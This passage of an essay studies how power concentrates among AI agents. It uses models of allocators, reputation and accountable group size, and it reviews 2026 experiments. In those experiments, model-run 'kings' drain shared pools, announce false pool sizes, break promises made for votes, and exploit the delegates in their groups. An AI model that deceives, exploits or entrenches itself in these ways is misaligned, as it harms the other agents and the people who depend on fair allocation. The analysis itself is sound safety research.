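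In *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues propose building in a balance of power from the start by limiting each agent's abilities, permissions and resources so that no agent can dictate to the rest. Because the agent that coordinates the others could become a new single centre of power, they suggest giving coordinators narrow mandates, or using several independent coordinators that check each other. They accept that such a system would have less general ability for the same computing power, and that some work, such as open-ended research, may need more general agents. Their case rests on argument and analogy rather than a test of the whole design.

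A rising agent may join the incumbent instead of competing with it. The allocator can offer its most capable challenger a deputy's post with 150 hours. This deprives the opposition of its leader, and the allocator gives up much less than it would lose if it were defeated. Newcomers are more likely to stay independent if they can rise without the incumbent's approval.

### A stake in the rules

An agent stuck at 70 hours a month may do better by breaking into the system that records the allocations. Suppose it can expect 90 hours from the attempt, after allowing for the risk of failure and punishment. If honest work gives it a chance *q* of rising to 370 hours, it can expect 70 + 300*q* hours from that instead. Honest work is then better if *q* is above about 7%.

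The chance of promotion has to be credible. A human employee may work for years towards a promotion that never comes, but an AI agent with access to a full log of past promotions could estimate its chances at once. For AI agents, the idea that better prospects make weak agents more law-abiding is only an argument so far.

### How long an early lead lasts

In many systems, agents rise by building a reputation, and those with the best reputations get most of the work. A simple model shows how much luck alone can raise an agent's reputation. Two equally able agents, A and B, start with one reputation point each. The system assigns each task at random, with each agent's chance proportional to its points, and the agent that gets the task gains a point.

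If A gets the first task, it has two points to B's one, and so a two-in-three chance of getting the next. After two tasks, the score is equally likely to be 3–1, 2–2 or 1–3. After any number of tasks, every possible split is equally likely.

Mathematicians call this model Pólya's urn. According to *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* (Pemantle, 2007), each agent's share settles at a random level in the long run, in this case uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. In a fifth of cases, one of two equal agents therefore ends up with more than 90% of the points, and the leader's average share is 75%. A third agent that joins with one point when the others have 999 between them can expect a long-run share of only 0.1%, even if it is just as able.

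Now suppose the system assigns a fraction *e* of the tasks by an equal lottery and the rest by reputation. If A's share is ½ + *D*, its chance of getting the next task is

*e*/2 + (1 − *e*)(½ + *D*) = ½ + (1 − *e*)*D*

With *n* points in total, the next task therefore reduces A's lead, on average, from *D* to *D* × (1 − *e*/(*n* + 1)). Over many tasks these reductions multiply, and the lead shrinks roughly as *n*^(−*e*). If A leads by 3 points to 1 and a tenth of the tasks are assigned by lottery, A can still expect to hold about 63% of the points when the total reaches 4,000.

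The next table shows how much of an early lead remains, on average, after the total number of points has grown a thousandfold. The last column shows how much worse the lottery does than giving every task to the better agent when one agent succeeds at 90% of its tasks and the other at 70%.

| Tasks assigned by lottery | Early lead remaining | Successes lost per 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0 |
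| 5% | 71% | 0.5 |
| 10% | 50% | 1 |
| 25% | 18% | 2.5 |
| 50% | 3% | 5 |

Any lottery, however small, eventually brings equal agents back to equal shares. Pemantle describes a related model in which the winner of each draw gains, say, 1,000 points and the loser gains 1, yet the shares still converge to one half. *Friedman vs. Pólya* (Alves and Rosales, 2025) proves that such equalising draws need only happen occasionally, with any fixed probability. In its simulations, 5% of the draws were equalising, and the shares approached one half "although very slowly".

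For a designer, how quickly a lottery narrows the leader's lead matters more than the eventual result. With a 10% lottery, a system that already has 1,000 points and completes 1,000 tasks a month would take about 83 years to halve its leader's lead. Each lottery task has the most effect when there are few points, so a lottery works best early, before any agent has a long record.

Designers of markets for AI agents already face the problem of how newcomers can start without a record. *Anduin* (2026) proposes a reputation system based on records of who has paid whom, in which a new provider has no rating until at least one buyer with a related history has hired it. *AgentReputation* (2026) lists the same problem as an open challenge.

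*Internet 3.0* (2025) proposes a ranking rule that guarantees every agent a minimum score. Part of each agent's usage and competence scores comes from a fixed allowance instead of its record. If the allowance makes up 15% of all usage scores and ten agents share it equally, each agent gets at least 1.5% of the total. This ensures that customers can find newcomers, though they may still choose not to hire them.

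### Ways to keep positions open

Designers can keep powerful positions open in several ways, each with its own cost. Few of them have been tried on AI agents.

| Option | Cost in skill | Cost in continuity | Evidence from AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion on performance | Low if the measure is good | Low | Simulation only |
| Reputation that decays | The system forgets rare failures | Low | Argument only |
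| Term limits | Good incumbents must leave too | One handover per term | Recommended but untested |
| Rotation | Weaker agents get a turn | Frequent handovers | Tested among copies of one model |
| Selection by lot | The choice may fall on a weak agent | One handover per draw | Argument only |
| Caps on resources or selection | The best agent does less of the work | Low | One game and one simulation |
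| Portable reputation | Old records may not suit new tasks | Low | Argument only |
| Limited lifespans | The system loses what the agent has learned | High | Argument only |

**Elections and term limits.** Elections alone may not produce much turnover. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026), groups of five AI agents contributed to a shared pool under a manager that could reward or punish them. Every five rounds, the agents voted on who should manage. Groups whose agents all ran the same model never replaced their manager in 27 elections, and mixed groups did so in 4 of 48.

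Some voters opposed the incumbents but split their votes among the challengers, and the candidate with the most votes won even without a majority. For example, an incumbent with two votes out of five would beat three challengers with one each. A run-off between the top two candidates might have produced more turnover. Seyedin and colleagues recommend term limits but didn't test them.

Elections can protect a group from a bad leader. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) simulated groups sharing a resource that ran out if they overharvested it. Some groups had a fixed leader, while others elected one each cycle from four candidates with different attitudes to the group's welfare. Groups with elections achieved 17% more total welfare than groups with fixed leaders, and their resource lasted 35% longer.

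A good fixed leader could do better than elected ones. In groups of eight GPT-4o agents prompted to be truthful, average welfare was 221 under a fixed leader that cared about the group, 179 under elected leaders and 101 under a fixed leader that tried to outdo the others. The comparison is imperfect because the groups with elections also contained a wider mix of personalities.

Term limits guarantee turnover but weaken the incentive to behave well near the end. Suppose an allocator earns 10 hours a month for honest service and could steal 50 hours but would then lose its post. With eight months left, it would lose 80 hours by stealing, so it stays honest. With three months left, it would lose only 30, so it would come out ahead by stealing. A deposit of more than 50 hours, returned after an honest handover, would remove the temptation if the others were sure to notice the theft.

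Rotation barely reduced earnings in the experiments by Seyedin and colleagues. Across six models, agents earned an average of 302 tokens above their starting balance under a fixed manager, 295 under an elected one and 299 when the manager changed every round. But each group consisted of copies of one model, so rotation couldn't put a weaker agent in charge. In a separate test, four workers running Anthropic's Claude earned their group 1,480 tokens under a manager running xAI's Grok and 1,261 under one running Alibaba's Qwen. This is weak evidence, with only two trials of each pairing, but it suggests that rotation would reduce earnings more among agents of unequal ability.

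Overseers can rotate too. Human regulators often rotate staff so that they don't adopt the outlook of the firms they supervise, and *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* proposes doing the same with AI monitors. It also suggests changing agents' partners and model versions, because collusion depends on stable relationships.

A random draw prevents the allocator from choosing its successor. If the ten agents' skill scores run from 100 down to 82 in steps of two, a draw among all ten gives an average of 91, and a draw among the best three gives 98. A shortlist therefore keeps most of the skill, but whoever compiles it gains power over the result. The draw also needs a safeguard against false identities, since an operator that enters more agents has more chances to win.

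In the model with two equal agents, letting reputation decay makes the problem of old leads worse, although it may seem the obvious cure. When old points lose their value, an agent with a run of bad luck loses its reputation and, with it, the chance of new tasks. Eventually one agent has practically all the work.

Decay helps once the system assigns some tasks by lottery, because the lottery keeps either agent from dropping out permanently. If each new task reduces the value of all existing points by 1%, reputation depends mostly on the last hundred or so tasks. If the lottery assigns 10% of tasks, a lead then halves in about 700 tasks. Without decay, halving it would take about 100,000 tasks from a starting total of 100 points. The drawback is that old failures soon stop counting. An agent that fails badly once every 100 tasks on average has a 37% chance of a clean record over its last 100.

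*Selection as Power* (de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz, 2026) simulated a system that learned which of seven financial agents to choose for each task. Without limits, the most favoured agent's chance of selection reached 100% in fraud detection and 98.5% in payments monitoring. Limiting concentration and requiring a minimum level of exploration reduced these figures to 94% and 95%, with almost no loss in performance, but made no difference in a third scenario.

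De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz conclude that such limits prevent irreversible dominance, but an agent that gets 94% of the work is still dominant. The rewards were also artificial, and the evaluator never made mistakes. The $30 limit in the earlier game with four GPT-4o agents is better evidence for caps, because it was tight enough to constrain the strongest agent and raised average earnings. Tight caps reduce performance more when agents differ in skill. If one agent succeeds at 90% of tasks and the other at 70%, limiting the better one to 60% of the work results in 8 fewer successes per 100 tasks than giving it all the work.

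If agents can take their records from one system to another, a challenger that has done well elsewhere doesn't have to start with a single point. But incumbents can also carry their advantage into new fields. If tasks are assigned in proportion to points, an agent that arrives with 900 points has a 900 in 901 chance of getting the next task against a newcomer with one.

Limiting AI agents' lifespans would force turnover among them, as death does among human rulers. This would achieve little if an agent could leave its hours, allies and reputation to a copy of itself. Someone would also need enough control over the computers to enforce the limit, and that control would make them powerful.

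### Entrenchment, takeover and hope

Promoting agents on performance can entrench whoever chooses how performance is measured, as Törnberg warns. Suppose the ten agents score candidates out of 100 for skill and for experience. The allocator scores 80 and 100, and a challenger scores 95 and 0. If experience counts for 14% of the total, the allocator keeps its post without anyone falsifying a score. Even an accurate record may mostly reflect past opportunities, as it does in the model with two equal agents. Success per task is a fairer measure, but a newcomer needs tasks before it can have a success rate.

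Promotion also lets an agent steal more. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) models markets in which an AI agent's reputation determines how much work others entrust to it. A better reputation increases the agent's expected future income, but it also increases what the agent can gain from a single betrayal. Under some conditions, reputation alone can't keep the agent honest, and the system needs financial penalties as well.

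A deeper objection is that mobility changes who rules without reducing the ruler's power. If every allocator diverts 10 hours a month to itself, the others lose 120 hours a year whether one agent holds the post or twelve take turns. Taking turns at least prevents any one agent from building a lasting lead.

Frequent turnover can make a permanent takeover more likely, because it puts more agents in a position to attempt one. Suppose each new allocator has a 2% chance of using the post to lock the others out for good. The chance of this happening within five years is about 10% with yearly terms and about 70% with monthly terms. Monthly terms leave each allocator less time to prepare, but the chance per allocator would have to fall to about a twelfth of 2% to offset the larger number of allocators. Limits on what an allocator can do are therefore more important when the post changes hands often.

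Yet the hope of rising can lead weak agents to oppose such limits. If one of ten agents is the allocator and takes an extra 120 hours a year, any agent with more than a 10% chance of becoming the next allocator gains on average. If six agents each have a 12% chance and the other four have 7%, the six can vote down a cap on the allocator's share, even though nine of the ten lose in any given year.

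Bénabou and Ok (2001) studied this effect in incomes in *Social Mobility and the Demand for Redistribution*. People often say that poor majorities don't vote for heavy redistribution because they hope to become rich. Bénabou and Ok proved that such hopes can be realistic, though economists had often concluded that they must not be. Their proof requires that the policy last for some time, that voters not be too averse to risk, and that expected future income rise with current income at a diminishing rate.

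Suppose three agents have 40, 95 and 165 hours, an average of 100, and each agent's hours next month will be ten times the square root of its hours now. They will then have about 63, 97 and 128 hours, an average of 96. The first two agents would gain from sharing this month's hours equally, but only the first would gain from sharing next month's. A majority would therefore oppose equal shares for next month, even if all three agents predict their hours accurately. When luck also affects incomes, there can be a larger difference between how many people are below average now and how many expect to be later. In one of Bénabou and Ok's examples, three quarters of the population have below-average incomes, yet two thirds have above-average expected incomes for the next period.

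The effect seems weaker in practice. In US data, most people had above-average expected incomes only over a horizon of about twenty years. Bénabou and Ok think the desire for insurance against falling or stagnating incomes probably outweighed the hope of rising.

AI agents might be more susceptible, because an agent that maximises its average hours does not value insurance and would oppose a cap whenever its prospects were slightly better than average. This is an inference from the model, not a finding about real agents. If it is right, the ten agents should settle the allocator's powers before any of them becomes a favourite for the post. While their chances are equal, none of them gains on average from a more powerful allocator, and even a slight dislike of risk would make them prefer the cap.

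## How power is distributed and used in experiments with AI agents

Limits on the allocator matter most if AI agents tend to gather power and then use it against other agents. Of four relevant experiments published in 2026, three recorded how work, influence or resources spread through groups of agents. The fourth gave one agent power over a shared resource to see how much it would take.

### Busy agents

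In *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?*, Venkatesh and Cui (2026) ran about 98,000 trials with groups of 8 to 512 agents. In the main experiment, every agent ran GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and had the same basic instructions. The agents worked for 20 steps on problems in coding, planning, reasoning and question answering. Venkatesh and Cui recorded each contribution and whether it delegated part of a task, revised or contradicted an earlier contribution, or merged several into one.

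Larger groups shared the work less equally. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone contributes the same amount and approaches 1 when one agent does everything, rose from 0.20 with 8 agents to 0.39 with 512. In the groups of 512, the busiest tenth of agents did 29% of the work. Contributions that had already drawn responses tended to draw more, but this effect was much weaker than in the urn model of reputation. A contribution with ten times as much past activity was about 1.4 times as likely to draw the next response, compared with ten times as likely in the urn model.

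This kind of elite is far from dominant, since the busiest 51 agents did less than half as much as the other 461 combined. Venkatesh and Cui put the effective number of contributors at 64% of the group, equivalent to about 328 agents contributing equally. That would give an index of squared shares of around 30, far below the 1,800 threshold for a highly concentrated market. Comparing the agents' shares with perfectly equal ones also exaggerates the concentration, because some inequality arises by chance. If 512 agents made an average of three contributions each at random, the busiest tenth would make about 21% of them.

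The study measures activity and attention, which may have little to do with power. Other agents might rely on a busy agent, or they might keep having to correct it. No agent could deny another anything it needed. The share of work done by the busiest agents also depended on how the designers connected the agents. The busiest tenth did 17% of the work when the agents formed a chain, but 32% when they all communicated through a central agent or could all reach each other directly.

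The main practical harm was that large groups opened many lines of reasoning but merged few of them. Venkatesh and Cui tested a rule that made agents merge their work when this gap grew too wide. The rule raised success rates by 2% to 12%, depending on the task and how the agents were connected, and reduced the busiest agents' share of the work.

### Advice that others follow

*Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tried to measure influence among 18 agents run by the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. The agents lived in a simulated village and produced three goods over 30 rounds. Twelve belonged to two families of six, and the other six had no family. In each round, the agents formed communities, discussed what to produce and proposed how others should divide their labour. Each agent then decided how to divide its own. An agent had high "authority" if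 the others' decisions closely matched its proposals.

Authority remained unequal throughout. The number of proposals an agent made predicted its authority much better than its wealth or the complexity of its speeches did. The coefficient for proposals was 0.82 when all agents had the same skills and 0.78 when each group had its own speciality. Ji and colleagues conclude that agents gained authority by setting the agenda.

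The measure makes this conclusion less secure. An agent that made no proposals scored zero by definition, so part of the link comes from the measure itself. The agents also soon settled into specialised work, so an agent could score well by proposing what the others were going to do anyway. To separate influence from good prediction, the researchers would have to compare what agents did after hearing a proposal with what they would have done without it.

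The experiment's design probably also helped produce this order. Only 6.9% of proposals went from one family to the other, although almost a quarter of all pairs were cross-family. But the researchers had created the families and told the agents which one they belonged to. They had also given the agents modules for judging one another's conduct and tracking relationships. When they removed these modules, average authority fell from 0.186 to 0.056 with DeepSeek-V3 and from 0.382 to 0.234 with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The paper also lists results for GPT-4o-mini, but they are identical to DeepSeek's on almost every measure, so they add little as a separate test.

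The evidence that family ties confer authority is inconsistent. Two analyses used DeepSeek-V3 agents with equal skills. In one, agents who identified more strongly with the community tended to have more authority, but mainly if they were family members (coefficient 0.60). In the other, the coefficient was 0.07 and not statistically significant.

### An elected allocator

In *AI Agent Economics*, Zhang and Shang (2026) simulated worlds close to the example of the ten agents. Each world lasted 25 days and had six identical agents, all running either a GPT or a DeepSeek model. An agent started with 38 units of energy and used 3 a day, plus a little for each call to its model, so without work it would last less than two weeks. It dropped out when it had no energy left. Three cybersecurity puzzles each day gave 14, 22 and 34 units to the agents that solved them. Agents could also talk, give each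 other energy and elect one of themselves to office.

In six worlds, the election winner decided who got the puzzles. In six others, the agents held the same elections but the software assigned the puzzles at random, so the winner was a figurehead. The comparison separates the effect of real authority from that of having an election and a title.

Zhang and Shang measured inequality as the average of two Gini coefficients, one for puzzles assigned and one for energy. This average was 0.085 higher with a real allocator (an increase of 0.122 in the GPT worlds and 0.047 in the DeepSeek worlds). A difference at least this large would arise by chance 2.5% of the time, exactly the limit they had set in advance. Almost all of the increase came from energy, where the coefficient rose by 0.149, compared with 0.020 for assignments.

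| Average per world, or total where stated | Elected allocator | Figurehead |
|---|---|---|
| Largest share of time in office held by one agent | 55% | 45% |
| Assignments that favoured agents with less past work | 26% | 30% |
| Assignments that favoured agents with more past work | 13% | 16% |
| Longest time an agent went without work | 4.2 days | 5.7 days |
| Promises of work made by candidates (total) | 10 | 0 |
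| Votes exchanged for work (total) | 3 | 0 |

Elected allocators gave themselves work much more often than the random draw gave it to figureheads. Otherwise, they divided work between agents with more and less past work about as evenly as the draw did. Giving allocators real authority therefore increased inequality, but the day's work also went unassigned on 2.7 fewer days.

Of the three studies, this one comes closest to measuring power, since the allocator could decide whether another agent worked at all. But the effect on energy is fragile. The agents solved only 62 puzzles in the twelve worlds, about five in each, so one or two successes could determine which agent was rich. Agents that had dropped out counted as having zero energy, and agents were active for only 44% of the time they could have been. One agent may have held office for so long partly because few others were left to run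 against it.

Candidates sometimes promised work in return for support. One agent, A5, promised A4 a puzzle for its backing, but after winning the election gave that day's work to three others. It later admitted, "I made you a promise and I broke it." Such deals didn't depend on the fear of running out of energy, since they also occurred in four further worlds where energy was only a displayed number and no agent could drop out. Gifts of energy fell from 41 in the matching worlds to 1 in these, but candidates made 36 promises of work and exchanged work for votes five times. Half of all assignments favoured agents that had already had more work, compared with about 15% in the matching worlds. Part of this increase may be because all six agents stayed active, so there were more agents to pass over.

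Agents did not create a position of power that the designers had not provided in any of these studies. Zhang and Shang's agents competed for a powerful office once one existed. In a separate world with elections and energy but no puzzles, they exchanged 83 messages and never gave each other anything.

### The human experiments behind the AI game

Researchers have studied what people do with a strong position for longer than they have studied it in AI agents. One such study is *Bosses and Kings* (Cox, Ostrom and Walker, 2011). Elinor Ostrom's principles for managing shared resources also guided several of the proposals for accountability. In the experiment, groups of four people shared a pool of $120, from which each person could take up to $30. Every $3 that someone took was worth $1 to that person, while every $3 left in the pool was worth 75 cents to each of the four. Taking $3 therefore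 gained the taker 25 cents and cost each of the others 75 cents.

In one version, all four chose at the same time. In another, three "workers" chose first, and a "boss" saw what they had taken before choosing under the same $30 limit. In the third, a "king" also moved last but could take everything the three "peasants" had not taken. A king that cared only about money would have taken it all, since each group played just once. The 19 human kings took $18.16 on average.

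Kings took far less, $0.63 on average, in an equivalent game where members started with their own money and chose how much to put into a common fund. Cox, Ostrom and colleagues (2012), in *Provision versus Appropriation in Symmetric and Asymmetric Social Dilemmas*, found that unequal power lowered the group's efficiency more when people took from a pool than when they contributed to a fund. They explain this through reciprocity, since people may feel they owe more to someone who gave something than to someone who refrained from taking. Cox, Sadiraj and Walker (2024), in *Power asymmetry in repeated play of provision and appropriation games*, found that unequal power was also harmful when people played repeatedly.

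### AI bosses and kings

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, the source of the earlier evidence for a $30 limit, adapted the shared-pool game for AI agents, who played it over twelve rounds. After each round, the money left in the pool doubled, up to $120, but if less than $12 remained, the pool collapsed permanently. Starting with a full pool, four agents could sustain it indefinitely by taking a total of no more than $60 each round.

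A fourth version let the king announce the size of the pool, truthfully or falsely, before the peasants chose. The experiment covered eleven models from OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek. Each model played each version five times, with copies of itself in all four roles.

| Version | Power of the last agent to choose | Runs that lasted 12 rounds | Average rounds survived | Average group earnings |
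|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens | None, as all choose at once | 52 of 55 | 11.7 | $894 |
| Boss | Sees what others took | 36 of 55 | 9.5 | $712 |
| King | Also has no $30 limit | 15 of 55 | 5.0 | $340 |
| King that can lie | Also announces the pool's size | 7 of 55 | 3.7 | $249 |

Groups did worse when one agent had more power, and worst when the limit was removed. Results differed greatly between models, though. Kings run by Mistral Large 3 and Gemma 3 27B took everything the peasants had left and ended the game in the first round. With GPT-4o or Gemini 3.1 Flash as king, the pool lasted all twelve rounds in every run.

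Exploitation and collapse did not always go together. In one run, a GPT-4o-mini king took $72 from a pool of $78, which earned it $25.50 and destroyed the pool. If it had taken $18 a round and the peasants had carried on as before, it would have earned $252 over the game. Its choice was ruinous for the peasants and also poor planning for itself. The same model chose a sustainable amount in all 50 questions of a separate quiz, so it could do the calculation but did not apply it as king.

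GPT-5 exploited its workers more successfully. As boss it took about $30 in every round, and the workers kept the total just below $60 by taking about $9 each. The boss earned roughly $26 a round and each worker $19, and the pool survived all twelve rounds. Judged by survival alone, this would count as successful cooperation.

Sometimes the weaker agents destroyed the pool. Peasants run by o3, o4-mini and GPT-5 often reasoned that the king would take whatever they left, so they took as much as they could first. This ended cooperation, whatever the king intended. With Gemini 3.1 Flash, the peasants took more than a sustainable equal share in every round, but the king did so in only one round of twelve, and this restraint kept the group from collapsing.

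When kings could lie about the size of the pool, they announced a false figure in 108 of 115 rounds across the six models examined, mostly one that was too low. This had no statistically significant effect on how long the pool lasted, but it raised the king's average share of what the peasants left by about 9 percentage points. A king who lied did not always take money. In one opening round, an o3 king announced $80 when the pool held $120, and then took nothing.

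As king, GPT-4o showed restraint only while more rounds remained. In a typical run it took modest amounts for eleven rounds and about $75 in the twelfth and last, explaining that there was "no need to consider sustainability". If the peasants have left $84, taking $75 instead of $15 gains the king $5 and costs each peasant $15. Term limits give an allocator the same incentive to take more just before its term ends.

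The AI kings' last round is more comparable to the human experiment than their first, because the human kings played only once and had no future pool to protect. In the last round, GPT-4o's kings took about four times the human average of $18.16. In the first round, they took $17.40 on average, close to the human figure, while GPT-4o-mini's took $72.60.

The only check on the king's power in the experiment was a $30 limit, which turned the king into a "boss". The other agents could not fine the king, remove it or leave. In 30 matched pairs of runs from six models, the pool lasted longer with the limit in 22 pairs, equally long in 7 and for less time in 1. In GPT-5's runs, the pool lasted an average of 3.8 rounds without the limit and 12 with it.

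### How far simulated societies can be trusted

Role labels alone don't explain these results, though they could lead a model to act out a story about greedy kings. When the experimenter repeated the king game with the neutral names "Agent A" and "Agent D", GPT-4o still preserved the pool in all five runs and GPT-4o-mini still destroyed it in all five. When Zhang and Shang replaced political terms with neutral symbols, their agents still competed for office.

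Other parts of the prompts may matter more. The peasants were reminded that the king could take everything, which encourages them to take it first. The lying king was told that its figure need not be true and was asked to explain its "strategy", so the 108 false announcements are weak evidence that agents deceive others unprompted. Ji and colleagues told their agents to think of one another as "allies, neutral agents, and adversaries", so it is less surprising that they formed factions.

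Groups made up of copies of one model also cause a statistical problem. In the king games, the models ran at a setting that makes their answers nearly repeatable, and several produced identical results in all five runs. The 55 runs of each version are therefore closer to eleven observations than to 55. Copies also tend to fail together. When one Llama 3.3 70B peasant misjudged how far the pool had shrunk, so did the other two. A mixed group might contain a more cautious agent, or a stronger one better able to exploit the rest, but nobody has tried the king game with one.

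The experiments lasted between 12 and 30 rounds, too short for slow ways of concentrating power, such as filling posts with allies. In the king games, the prompt stated how many rounds remained, so an open-ended game might produce more restraint, but it would also give a ruler more time to entrench itself.

The agents' actions had no consequences outside these simulations. Agents do respond to simulated stakes, since gifts disappeared in the worlds where energy was meaningless. But a model may play a game about dollars to win and handle real computing hours more carefully, or it may behave well in a game and badly when it has something real to gain. We can't tell from these experiments which is more likely. Newer models may also behave differently, and not necessarily better, since GPT-5 was a more destructive king than the older GPT-4o.

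People who want checks on power from the start can fairly claim that unlimited power over a shared resource is dangerous with many current models, and that a limit usually helps. The experiments don't yet support accountability or upward mobility as checks, because the kings didn't have to answer to anyone and couldn't lose their position. The experiments didn't test transparency fairly either, because the peasants received a history of earlier rounds but could respond to a greedy king only by taking more themselves.

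People who put order first can point to Zhang and Shang's allocators, which assigned work more reliably than the random draw, and to the kings that showed restraint when their peasants did not. They can also object that the king game cannot show whether strong agents would keep the peace, because a king could take money but could not stop a greedy peasant.

The citizens' success is harder for them to explain, since groups without a ruler kept the pool going in 52 of 55 runs. Their best reply is that the software acted as an enforcer. It prevented every agent in these groups from taking more than $30, counted the money correctly and could not be bribed or attacked. In that sense the citizens already lived under a perfect Leviathan, and the kings were exempt from its rules.

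## How much openness a system can bear and stay stable

In the king games, nobody could join or leave a group or replace a king. A system is more open when agents can more easily enter or leave it, challenge its decisions and replace those in charge. It is stable if it keeps its commitments and continues its work through shocks, such as an attack or the sudden loss of a member. Whether openness reduces stability, as people who put order first expect, depends partly on whether they mean the stability of the system or of its ruler.

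### Stable systems and stable rulers

Suppose the ten agents run computing jobs that take three months each. An allocator that stays in office for five years still makes the system unstable if it cancels a fifth of the jobs halfway through to free computing hours for its allies. The system can stay stable with a new allocator every month if each one has to honour all earlier grants, because nearly every job may then finish.

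Losing a ruler does the most damage when the system's commitments depend on that ruler personally. For example, if only the allocator has a record of which jobs are half finished, removing it will ruin those jobs. A shared record of grants that binds whoever holds the office makes turnover much less damaging.

Engineers have a definition of stability for groups that have no ruler at all. As *Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2017) points out, a group with constant arrivals and departures never settles into one final state. Franceschelli and Frasca (2019), in *Stability of Open Multi-Agent Systems and Applications to Dynamic Consensus*, therefore call such a group stable if it stays within a limited distance of its target, which is the state it would reach if its membership stopped changing. For example, devices on a power grid might each try to track the group's average power use while other devices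 connect and disconnect. They prove that a group that starts close enough to its target stays within roughly

*R = (B + H) / (1 − γ/β)*

where *B* is how far the target can move in one step, *H* is how much error newcomers can bring, *γ* is the share of the existing error that remains after each correction, and *β²* is the smallest fraction of its size that the group can shrink to in one step.

Suppose 80% of the error remains after each correction. If the group never shrinks, its error stays within 5 times the combined disturbance *B + H*. If the group can lose 19% of its members in a step, the limit rises to 9 times, and at 36% the formula gives no limit. If only half the error remains after each correction, losing 19% of members raises the limit only from 2 times the disturbance to 2.25. A system that corrects its error faster can therefore bear more turnover. But these agents all follow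 the same procedure honestly, and none tries to profit from its position.

### When the threat of leaving works

*The Delegation Dilemma* (Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis, 2026) models agents that do try to profit. Agents can stay independent or join a group as delegates, letting its "centre" make decisions for them. Each group splits a fixed cost equally every round. Delegates also lose something by giving up control of their own affairs. The centre can exploit any delegate by taking a fixed amount from it each round. Membership is fixed for a term of several rounds, after which delegates can leave.

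Suppose the fixed cost is 10 hours a round, and a delegate loses 6 hours by giving up control and another 4 to exploitation. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues used these proportions in their experiment.

An independent agent pays the whole 10 hours. In a group of two, a delegate would pay 5 hours as its share and lose 6 more, which is worse. In a group of three, it pays 3.3 and loses 6, a total of 9.3, so joining is worthwhile if the centre is honest. In general, a group of *m* agents pays for itself if

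*m ≥ κ / (κ − ℓ)*

where *κ* is the fixed cost and *ℓ* is the loss of control. Here the result is 2.5, so the smallest worthwhile group has three members.

There is also a maximum group size above which delegates can't keep the centre honest by threatening to leave. The centre carries a share of the fixed workload too, so each departure adds to its hours, but adds less in a larger group. In a group of three, one departure raises the centre's share from 3.3 hours to 5. In a group of eight, one departure raises it only from 1.25 hours to 1.43.

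The limit depends on how much the centre gains from exploiting one delegate and how much it loses afterwards. A term lasts five rounds, and the whole interaction has a 1% chance of ending after each round. At 4 hours a round, exploitation therefore brings in 19.6 hours on average, slightly less than the 20 from a full term. The delegate then leaves for good, and the centre bears a larger share of the burden for the rest of the interaction, about 95 rounds on average.

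| Group size | Extra cost to the centre per round | Expected total cost | Does exploitation pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.67 hours | 158.5 hours | No |
| 5 | 0.50 | 47.5 | No |
| 7 | 0.24 | 22.6 | No |
| 8 | 0.18 | 17.0 | Yes |
| 14 | 0.05 | 5.2 | Yes |

The largest accountable group therefore has seven members. The general condition is

*m(m − 1) ≤ α κ δ^L / (d(1 − δ^L))*

where *α* is the chance that exploitation leads the delegate to leave, *δ* is the chance that the interaction continues after each round, *L* is the number of rounds in a term, and *d* is what exploitation takes per round. With these numbers the right side is 48.5, and 7 × 6 = 42 is below it while 8 × 7 = 56 is above.

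On these assumptions, ten agents are too many for one accountable allocator and must be split into two or three groups. Thirty agents need between five and ten groups. If giving up control meant losing 9 hours instead of 6, no group size would work, because a group would need ten members to make up for the loss, and a centre with ten members would exploit them.

Longer terms make commitments more reliable but delay departures. With one-round terms, the threat of leaving can restrain a centre with up to 16 members. This limit falls to 5 with ten-round terms and to 3 with twenty-round terms. The limit also falls to 5 if exploitation leads to a departure only half the time.

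Larger groups could still be accountable if delegates left together or a forum could fine the centre. But the limit also assumes that nobody replaces a delegate that leaves. By the same arithmetic, the centre gains from exploitation if it can fill the vacancy within about 200 rounds in a group of seven, or within 13 even in a group of three.

### Thirty agents and their centres

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues then ran five pairs of simulations with 30 agents, each using GPT-6 Luna, the smaller of two OpenAI models in the study. Each run lasted 20 terms of five rounds. In one run of each pair, a single centre began with all 30 agents in its group. In the other, all the agents began free, one volunteered to become a centre, and the rest chose whether to join it.

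After each term, the software removed every exploited delegate from its group. Centres could step down, delegates could leave, and free agents could volunteer to lead a new group. A delegate that had left a centre could not return immediately, but before each later choice it had a 50% chance of regaining the option to return.

| Result | Single centre at the start | All free at the start |
|---|---|---|
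| Terms with at least two groups of 3 to 7 | 55 of 100 | 62 of 100 |
| Agents' time spent in groups of 3 to 7 | 24.6% | 29.2% |
| Delegates' time under exploitation after the first term | 52.9% | 42.2% |
| Centres' share of the gains from grouping | 104.4% | 91.9% |

Several centres emerged in all ten runs, but no arrangement lasted. Large groups attracted members because they split the cost more ways, and some grew to 14. Their centres then exploited members, the members left, and new groups formed. In the runs that began with a single centre, delegates overall ended up worse off than if they had stayed independent, which is why the centres' share exceeds 100%.

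The single centre broke up in all five of these runs. This counts against the claim that one centre is the stable outcome, but only where agents are free to leave. The software guaranteed that freedom, and no centre could use force to keep its members. The experiment also required only two groups of suitable size to count as having several centres, although at least five would be needed for all 30 agents to have an accountable centre.

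The researchers gave GPT-6 Sol, the larger model, the same choices Luna had faced, without showing it Luna's decisions. Both almost always volunteered to lead (Luna in 97% of cases and Sol in 99%), but Sol began new exploitation more often, in 41.8% of 1,988 cases compared with 31.8% for Luna. Even in groups of three to seven, where the theory predicts honesty, the rates were 31% for Sol and 21% for Luna.

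In the 440 cases where only Sol chose to exploit, Luna's explanations focused on the higher costs it would bear after members left, while Sol's mostly cited the likelihood that other agents would replace them. Sol was probably closer to the truth, because centres could recruit easily. Free agents could not see how a centre had treated others, so they had little reason to avoid an exploitative one. A public record of exploitation might have made vacancies harder to fill, though nobody tested this.

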